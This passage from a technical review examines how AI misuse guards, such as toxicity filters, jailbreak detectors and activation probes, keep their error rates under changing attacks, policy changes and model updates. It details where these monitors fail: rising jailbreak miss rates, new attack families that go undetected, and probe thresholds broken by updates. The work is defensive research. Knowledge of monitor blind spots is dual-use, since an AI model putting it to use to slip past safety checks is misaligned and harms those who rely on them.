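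Their toxicity test used 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. The language model GPT-2 continued each prompt, and a classifier scored the continuation for toxicity. The researchers grouped the prompts into four blocks by how toxic the prompts themselves were, and tried all 24 orders of the blocks. Before seeing each score, the method had to set a limit that the score would exceed only 10% of the time. The table shows how often scores exceeded the limit in the first 150 prompts after each change of block, and gives results for five kinds of simulated data.

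| Method | Simulated data | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Recent data, no update | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| ACI with a short window of recent data | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| ACI with a longer window | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |

The update accounts for most of the improvement, and the weights add almost nothing. A method can also lower its error rate by setting higher limits, so the researchers compared PromptShift-CRC with plain ACI at the same average limit. The difference was at most 0.55 percentage points on any simulated stream and 0.1 points on the toxicity data, where it was no larger than its standard error.

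One reason is that the weights were nearly equal. For a prompt from the most toxic block, past prompts from the same block received only 1.03 times the weight of others. Sharper weights distinguished between prompts but brought no consistent gain, even when Opoku and Banahene made each block recur several times. DtACI, which runs ACI with several step sizes and favours those that have worked best, did as well or better in most settings without similarity weights.

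PromptShift-CRC has a modest practical advantage in that it always did better than plain ACI with the worst window. The best of the five windows for plain ACI was the shortest on the simulated data and the longest on the toxicity data. An operator who doesn't know how quickly attacks change might therefore value avoiding the worst window more than a small average gain.

PromptShift-CRC's error rate varied over time. On the toxicity data, it was 12.1% in the first 25 prompts after a change and 9.0% in the next 125. On the simulated data, it averaged close to 10%, but the worst stretch of 120 steps averaged 18.6%.

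Unfamiliar prompts did not reliably lead to more errors. On the toxicity data, the 10% of prompts least similar to earlier ones had an error rate 4.4 percentage points lower than the rest, so an operator who tightened the guard whenever traffic looked new would have done so at the wrong times.

Only 4.1% of continuations had a toxicity score above 0.5, and 81% scored below 0.01, so many of the errors were harmless texts that scored slightly above a very low limit. The test supports the update as a way to follow a changing score distribution, but its error rates do not measure a guard's miss rate, the share of harmful texts it would let through.

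### Limiting the worst toxic outputs

Many mild failures can produce the same average loss as a few severe ones. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead limits conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst share of cases. In its main toxicity results, the target is an average toxicity of at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst 15% of rounds.

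The method adjusts two numbers after each round. One estimates where the worst 15% of losses begin. The other is the filter's threshold, which moves in the same way as ACI's working level but responds to a loss that gives extra weight to the amount by which toxicity exceeds the estimated starting point. If $c_t$ is that point and $R_t$ is the toxicity in round $t$, the loss is

$$c_t + \frac{\max(R_t-c_t,\,0)}{0.15}.$$

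The best fixed value of $c$ makes the average of this expression equal to the average of the worst 15%. The method has to learn that value while attackers may be changing the data, so its guarantee is weaker than ACI's. The possible excess over the target shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$. With the constants in the proof, the bound after 10,000 rounds allows an average of about 0.26 in the worst 15%, and the bound on the excess falls below 0.01 only after more than two million rounds.

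Chen and colleagues tested the method on responses from Llama 3.2-3B to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human judges. The filter used a version of Detoxify that they had deliberately biased by training it only on the most and least toxic examples. They ran one stream with steady sampling, one in which toxic responses gradually became more common, and one with sudden jumps.

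The method kept the measured tail average close to 0.1 in all three streams, although the average fluctuated more when the data changed. On the changing streams, the method made the filter substantially stricter over time. A fixed threshold based on the first 1,000 samples also met the target, but it filtered so strictly that the tail average was far below 0.1. The adaptive method's benefit here was therefore withholding fewer responses.

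A withheld response counts as zero toxicity, so the method needs no labels for the responses it blocks. It needs a toxicity rating for every response it shows, however. The second classifier supplied these ratings here, but getting them from people would be expensive.

Like a cap on the joint rate, the target can be too weak for rare misuse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are attacks, each would cause the maximum loss of 1 if passed, and all other prompts cause none. A guard that passes all 10 attacks still meets the 0.1 target, because its average loss in the worst 150 rounds is 10/150, or about 0.067.

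### Gradual and abrupt changes in extraction and question answering

Kotte tested ACI on extracting names from text, answering questions and multiple-choice classification. To simulate gradual change, Kotte ordered news articles by publication and trivia questions by source document, then calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the last 40%. Fixed thresholds missed the error target in 15 of 25 settings (60%), while ACI missed it in one (4%). When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, violations rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with ACI.

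Kotte studied abrupt changes by calibrating on one dataset and testing on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset pair, the model's error rate on the new data was at least 40%, compared with a target of 10%. ACI missed the target in 14 of the 16 combinations at each of seven step sizes, and fixed thresholds also missed it in 14.

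Kotte's update appears to move the threshold in the wrong direction. The system answers when its confidence is at least $\lambda$, but the printed formula lowers $\lambda$ after an error, which makes the system answer more often. The results suggest that the code did the same. After moving from news to social media, the smallest model answered 99% of cases and got 53% of those wrong. With 1,287 test cases and a step of 0.01, an update in the right direction should have kept wrong answers to at most about 18% of all cases, unless the threshold reached the end of its range. Larger steps also made the system abstain less, although errors this common should have made it abstain more.

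The 14 failures are therefore poor evidence about ACI itself. If the same code produced the favourable results for gradual change, those also need caution, because a threshold that started high would keep rising until the system answered nothing and so had no violations.

Even a correct update could not have reliably met Kotte's target, which was a low error rate among answered cases. The update counts each declined case as zero error and controls the average over all cases. If the system answers a quarter of cases and wrong answers make up 10% of all cases, 40% of its answers are wrong. An operator who applies ACI to attacks to limit the miss rate would not have this problem, because the miss rate is a share of all attacks and a blocked attack correctly counts as zero.

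### Certifying a threshold before using it

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a more cautious method, CSA, which releases no answers until there is evidence that some threshold is safe. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, CSA runs a betting test like that of Xu and colleagues on the error rate among the answers that the threshold would release. It then uses the most permissive threshold that has passed.

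The intended users are organisations such as hospitals that run their own specialist models and can check each answer automatically. The tests cover medicine, science, law, finance and mathematics, but not harm detection. To test robustness to shift, Khosravi and Huo sorted questions by the model's confidence and rearranged them into 16 adversarial orderings, 12 of medical exam questions and 4 of school mathematics. They ran each ordering ten times.

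| Method | Orderings with a violation | Orderings with no answers released | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 160 |
| Conformal risk control, fixed threshold | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 of 160 |
| ACI | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 135 of 160 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 of 160 |

CSA released nothing in 9 of the 16 orderings, although the abstract says it avoids both violations and complete refusal in every test. The fixed threshold refused just as often and still had violations in four orderings, so refusal does not fully explain CSA's advantage. The comparison puts ACI at a disadvantage because ACI does not guarantee that the error rate among released answers stays below the target at every moment.

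The error rate can also exceed the target without counting as a "violation". In a separate test on mathematics problems with a 40% target, CSA's running error rate reached 57.7% at one point. Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because their criterion for that test allows for sampling error. The criterion also excludes the first 500 released answers, even though they motivate the method partly by the harm that an early cluster of failures can cause.

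CSA's proof assumes that a threshold that is safe now will stay safe, or nearly so, until the method next restarts its tests, so it does not cover arbitrary shifts. In the basic version, a certified threshold stays certified permanently, and the method would keep using it even if a new attack made it unsafe. Restarting the tests at fixed intervals limits this risk, but each restart requires roughly 100 to 400 rounds to certify a threshold, during which the system releases nothing.

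### Why withholding certification requires full feedback

Full feedback means the method receives the correct label for every case, including those it declined. CSA in its standard form has full feedback, as does the monitor that Kotte proposes as an alternative to ACI. Both can therefore decline every case and still collect evidence on how each threshold would have performed. They keep declining while that evidence is bad and start to release answers if it improves.

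ACI cannot keep blocking cases in this way. When it blocks everything, it records no errors, and each step without an error loosens the threshold, so it will eventually let cases through whether or not they have become safer. Labels for blocked cases would not change this, because the update would still count a blocked attack as a success and loosen the threshold to raise the error rate to its target. A monitor that requires evidence before release can keep blocking, because its guarantee only sets an upper limit on the error rate.

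Kotte's monitor avoided violations in the 16 transfers only by declining every case. With the target relaxed to 40%, it answered 56% of cases in one transfer, from news to social media, without a violation. On data without a shift, it answered 65% of cases in a structured extraction task at the 10% target. A version that saw labels only for released answers violated the target in 14 of the 16 transfers.

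According to Khosravi and Huo, CSA does not certify a threshold without evidence even when feedback is late or incomplete. If labels arrive late, the operator can process them in batches without invalidating the tests, but the current threshold stays in use in the meantime. If the operator checks only released answers, CSA gets no evidence about more permissive thresholds, so it can never loosen the current one.

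Full feedback for a guard would require people to judge the prompts it blocks as well as those it allows. When checks are expensive, Khosravi and Huo suggest judging only a random share of cases. This keeps the tests valid but, like random sampling in Xu and colleagues' method, may not reduce the total number of labels, because checking 5% of prompts could make certification take up to 20 times as long. Until a threshold passes the tests, the guard has to block every prompt or send it to review.

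## Evidence from attacks and models that change over time

In most experiments so far, researchers designed the shift themselves, for example by corrupting images, reordering questions or holding out an attack strategy. How much protection an operator needs depends on how fast real attacks and models change. In the most detailed collection of dated jailbreaks, a frozen detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. A single update to the underlying model can change a guard's error rates much more.

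### Ten months of jailbreak prompts

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. The researchers collected about 900 of the jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. New jailbreaks therefore appear in a realistic order, but the data don't show how often people used each one.

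A detector trained on the first month and left unchanged had a miss rate that rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A 28-day window contains roughly 360 jailbreaks, so misses rose from about one to about 20 per window.

If those figures are accurate, attacks that the detector misses became about 27 times as common among all attacks. Any valid cap on the density ratio would have to be at least that high, compared with 3.5 in the earlier role-play example. To keep the miss rate below 5% after such a shift, an operator would have to calibrate to 0.18%, which takes at least 549 harmful prompts, none of them missed. This detector was accurate enough to make such a strict target practical, but many guards are not.

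The factor of 27 is very uncertain because it is based on about one early miss. The prompts are also far from independent, because the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 76 reusable texts, each combined with different harmful requests. One newly popular text could therefore account for much of the increase.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions. This cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the same result as retraining on human labels. It worked because the detector was nearly always right and the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to label most new variants correctly before they changed further.

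The detector's own labels were much less useful when there was less labelled data at the start. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining interval | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | one week | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | one week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | one month | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
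| One week | two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining the detector on only the most uncertain tenth of each week's prompts also gave worse results than never retraining it. At a 1% false alarm rate, the miss rate was 3.2% with this retraining and 2.0% without any.

These comparisons set each detector's threshold to give the stated false alarm rate on the test data, which an operator cannot do in advance. In the last month, 0.1% of benign prompts is only about two prompts. An operator would also have to recalibrate after each retraining, because the scores change. Recalibrating on the detector's own labels would repeat the flaw of pseudo-calibration, since last week's missed attacks would enter the calibration data as benign.

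Retraining did little to help the detector catch attacks of a completely different kind. On two families of automatically generated attacks that were absent from the dataset, the continuously retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful output. Results from the gradual drift of 2023 therefore provide little evidence about how well detection works when attackers adopt a new technique.

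For such cases, Piet and colleagues built an active monitor that classifies a prompt by its effect. It selects prompts to which the main model gave a harmful answer. A language model then separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and the monitor replaces the request with ten other known harmful ones. If a small test model's answers contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor labels the surrounding text a jailbreak.

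The monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks in the original data at a false alarm rate of 1%, but 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new families. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, because it starts only after that answer. Its main use for calibration would be to find recent attacks for people to label. Those examples would still be a biased sample, because the monitor looks only for jailbreaks that succeed and work with many different requests.

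### When the correct label changes

Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts may change but each prompt's correct label stays the same. This is reasonable for their dataset, where they applied one definition of a jailbreak throughout, but less so for a guard that enforces a company's rules.

Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises the policy every year, and most of this year's changes clarify existing rules. But some change what users may do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the new policy ends a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. The same request from a campaign for such targeting could therefore violate the policy on 11 November and be acceptable the next day. Anthropic enforces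 its rules through detection and monitoring (*Usage Policy*, 2026), so the change affects its classifiers as well as its users.

Retraining on old predictions would carry the old rule forward, and density ratios cannot correct for a changed rule. But the operator knows which rules changed and when, so people can relabel the affected calibration examples. The guard also has to follow the new rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards on cases where the same picture requires different decisions under different policies, and finds that existing models often recognise risky content but do not reliably apply the changed policy.

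### Updates to the underlying model

Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Probes need little compute, but replacing the language model changes their input even if users send the same prompts. The operator causes this shift, often without meaning to change the guard.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. For each case, they trained five probes and redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times.

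The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The worst case was an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Eight of those ten cases were among the first nine, most of which were also updates from a base version to an instruction-tuned one. An operator of a working chatbot is more likely to replace one instruction-tuned release with the next, and the study includes four such updates.

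| Update | False alarm rate after, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 times | 74% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 times | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 times | 74% | 70% |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73% | 74% |

The Mistral update is the most serious for misuse, since the miss rate rose from 26% to 63%. After the Qwen update, the false alarm rate hardly changed, but the guard missed about five percentage points more of the harmful prompts, so an operator should not check false alarms alone. For Llama and Qwen, the default instructions in the prompt changed along with the model, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

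Updates meant to improve safety may disturb a probe more than other updates do. Shire and Kim trained one Mistral model further on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with one of the safety datasets. They ran each kind of training only once.

Common checks would have missed these failures. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether a probe is outdated by measuring how well it still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0058 in Shire and Kim's 18 cases, and Duan's criteria flagged none of them. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but many benign prompts can cross the threshold.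 Duan also repaired outdated probes by mapping the new activations back to the old ones. When Shire and Kim tried this, the ranking remained good, but one version of the repair left the false alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

Resetting the threshold worked much better. In the first nine cases, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold from the resulting scores. The average false alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, without any new labels.

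They do not claim a finite-sample guarantee for this reset, but the rank argument gives one for the average rate. If the stored prompts are exchangeable with new benign prompts and no scores tie, a new prompt reaches the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. The true rate after any single reset would still vary around that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Exchangeability would fail if the new model's developers had trained it on the stored prompts, which is a real risk with public datasets.

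The reset controls only false alarms. In the worst Mistral case, the guard caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. An operator who wants to limit misses should instead rescore stored harmful prompts and recalibrate on them. The update changes only the scores, so the old labels are still correct, and ordinary conformal calibration works again if the traffic is unchanged. This makes a model update much easier to handle than a new attack. An output guard would need more work, because the new model writes different responses, which people would have to label.

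All this requires the operator to know that an update has happened. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that scores from Perspective API, Google's hosted toxicity classifier, varied significantly between evaluation periods. Operators who rely on a hosted classifier could detect such changes by regularly rescoring a fixed set of prompts.

### Detecting an unfamiliar source of attacks

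An operator cannot rescore examples of an attack that nobody has collected. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents Persist-3, a detector meant to flag when recent attacks no longer resemble any known source. The paper defines a source as one attack method used against one model. Leong's score monitor reacts to any sufficiently large change in the distribution of scores, whereas Persist-3 is meant to ignore a switch between two known sources.

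For each known source $k$, Persist-3 measures how far the activations of a new prompt $x$ are from those typical of that source. It converts this distance into a conformal p-value, $p_k(x)$, as ConformalGuard does with suspicion scores. The p-value is roughly the share of calibration prompts from source $k$ that are at least as far away, so a small value means the prompt would be unusual for that source.

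One small p-value is weak evidence, so Persist-3 averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each known source $k$. It raises an alarm if the lowest of these averages stays at or above a threshold $\tau$ for three prompts in a row. It uses the lowest average because prompts from one known source look unusual for all the others. In the main experiment $\tau$ was 2.556, so an alarm required the geometric mean of the p-values to be below about 8% even for the best-matching source.

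Suppose the last 12 prompts all come from one known source with $n$ calibration prompts, and let $\mu$ be the average of $-\log p$ for that source's own prompts, which is normally about 1. If $\tau$ is greater than $\mu$, Qian and colleagues prove that the probability of meeting the alarm condition at a given time is at most about

$$\exp\left(-\frac{22\,(\tau-\mu)^2}{(\log(n+1))^2}\right).$$

With 99 calibration prompts and a threshold of 2.556, the bound is about 8%. Summed over 1,000 prompts, it far exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit false alarms over a long stream. It also doesn't ensure a false alarm rate chosen in advance, because the researchers select $\tau$ based on its performance on validation streams. A window that mixes prompts from two known sources can also cause an alarm, since neither source explains the whole window.

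False alarms were much rarer in practice. The experiments used 11 attack sources and four models, and treated each source in turn as unseen. Each stream contained 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen source halfway through. The comparison method, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the entire stream and has no proven guarantee.

| Detector | Unseen sources detected | Alarms on streams from one known source | Alarms after a switch between known sources |
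|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |

SR-DKW was better or equal on every measure. Persist-3's advantage is that prompts from an old source stop affecting its decision after 12 new ones. Both detection rates are uncertain because there were only 11 sources. The 95% interval for Persist-3 runs from 33.5% to 62.7%.

Sources that resemble known ones are the hardest to detect. Across the 11 sources, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known source, as measured by the p-values. Qian and colleagues also prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector based on those values can distinguish them. Because the guard uses different scores, it could miss far more attacks from the new source than from the known one without triggering an alarm. Conversely,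 the researchers point out that an alarm does not prove that coverage has fallen.

They also replayed recorded streams with two existing guards, escalating every prompt after an alarm. Persist-3 raised the share of successful attacks that the system escalated from 39.7% to 47.1% for one guard and from 30.4% to 37.4% for the other. SR-DKW raised them to 49.7% and 40.0%. These gains of 7 to 10 percentage points assume that escalation always prevents the harmful response. The system still failed to escalate at least half of the successful attacks.

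The streams contained only attacks, which is a major limitation. In ordinary traffic, most prompts are benign and would probably not resemble any known attack source, so Persist-3 might raise constant alarms. An operator would first have to separate likely attacks from other traffic, and the attacks that the guard misses are the hardest to include.

### Dated traffic and simulated streams

Dated traffic can show how large real shifts are and how quickly they happen, and it can reveal changes that a researcher might not think to simulate. In a test by Xin and colleagues on Civil Comments, a dated collection of online comments, an overall measure of change stayed below its alarm level even though the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points and the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments.

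A dated collection records only one history, so an operator can measure the miss rate month by month but cannot rerun 2023 to see how often a given method would have failed. The jailbreak collection is also short compared with *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset for studying changes in Android malware that covers more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so their data cannot show how a particular threshold would change attackers' behaviour.

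Researchers can repeat simulated streams hundreds of times with a known moment of change, so they can estimate false alarm and detection rates. They can't use these streams to learn how often new sources appear in practice, because they set that frequency themselves. A detection rate of 45.8% was measured on 11 chosen attack methods, and future methods may be more or less similar to known ones.

The most direct test of a conformal guarantee would be to calibrate a conformal threshold on misuse traffic from one period and then measure its coverage on later traffic, but a limited search of arXiv found no study that does this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, held-out attack strategies occasionally broke Conf-Guard's guarantee, but those strategies have no dates. Malware research is closer, since *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes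 two systems that use conformal methods to withhold uncertain predictions as malware changes.

A result from network security suggests that even an accurate classifier could do badly on such a test. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports that two language models calibrated on one dataset still correctly classified 77% to 78% of cases from another. But their conformal sets, which had a 90% coverage target, never contained the correct label, because the models' confidence had fallen below the cutoff set during calibration. The change between datasets was abrupt, so gradual drift may reduce coverage much less.

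A researcher could already run a first test on Piet and colleagues' data by training a classifier on part of the first month, calibrating it on the rest with a 5% target miss rate, and recording the miss rate in each later month. With about 390 jailbreaks per month, the standard error at a 5% miss rate would be about 1.1 percentage points if the prompts were independent. The actual error would be larger because so many prompts share the same text.
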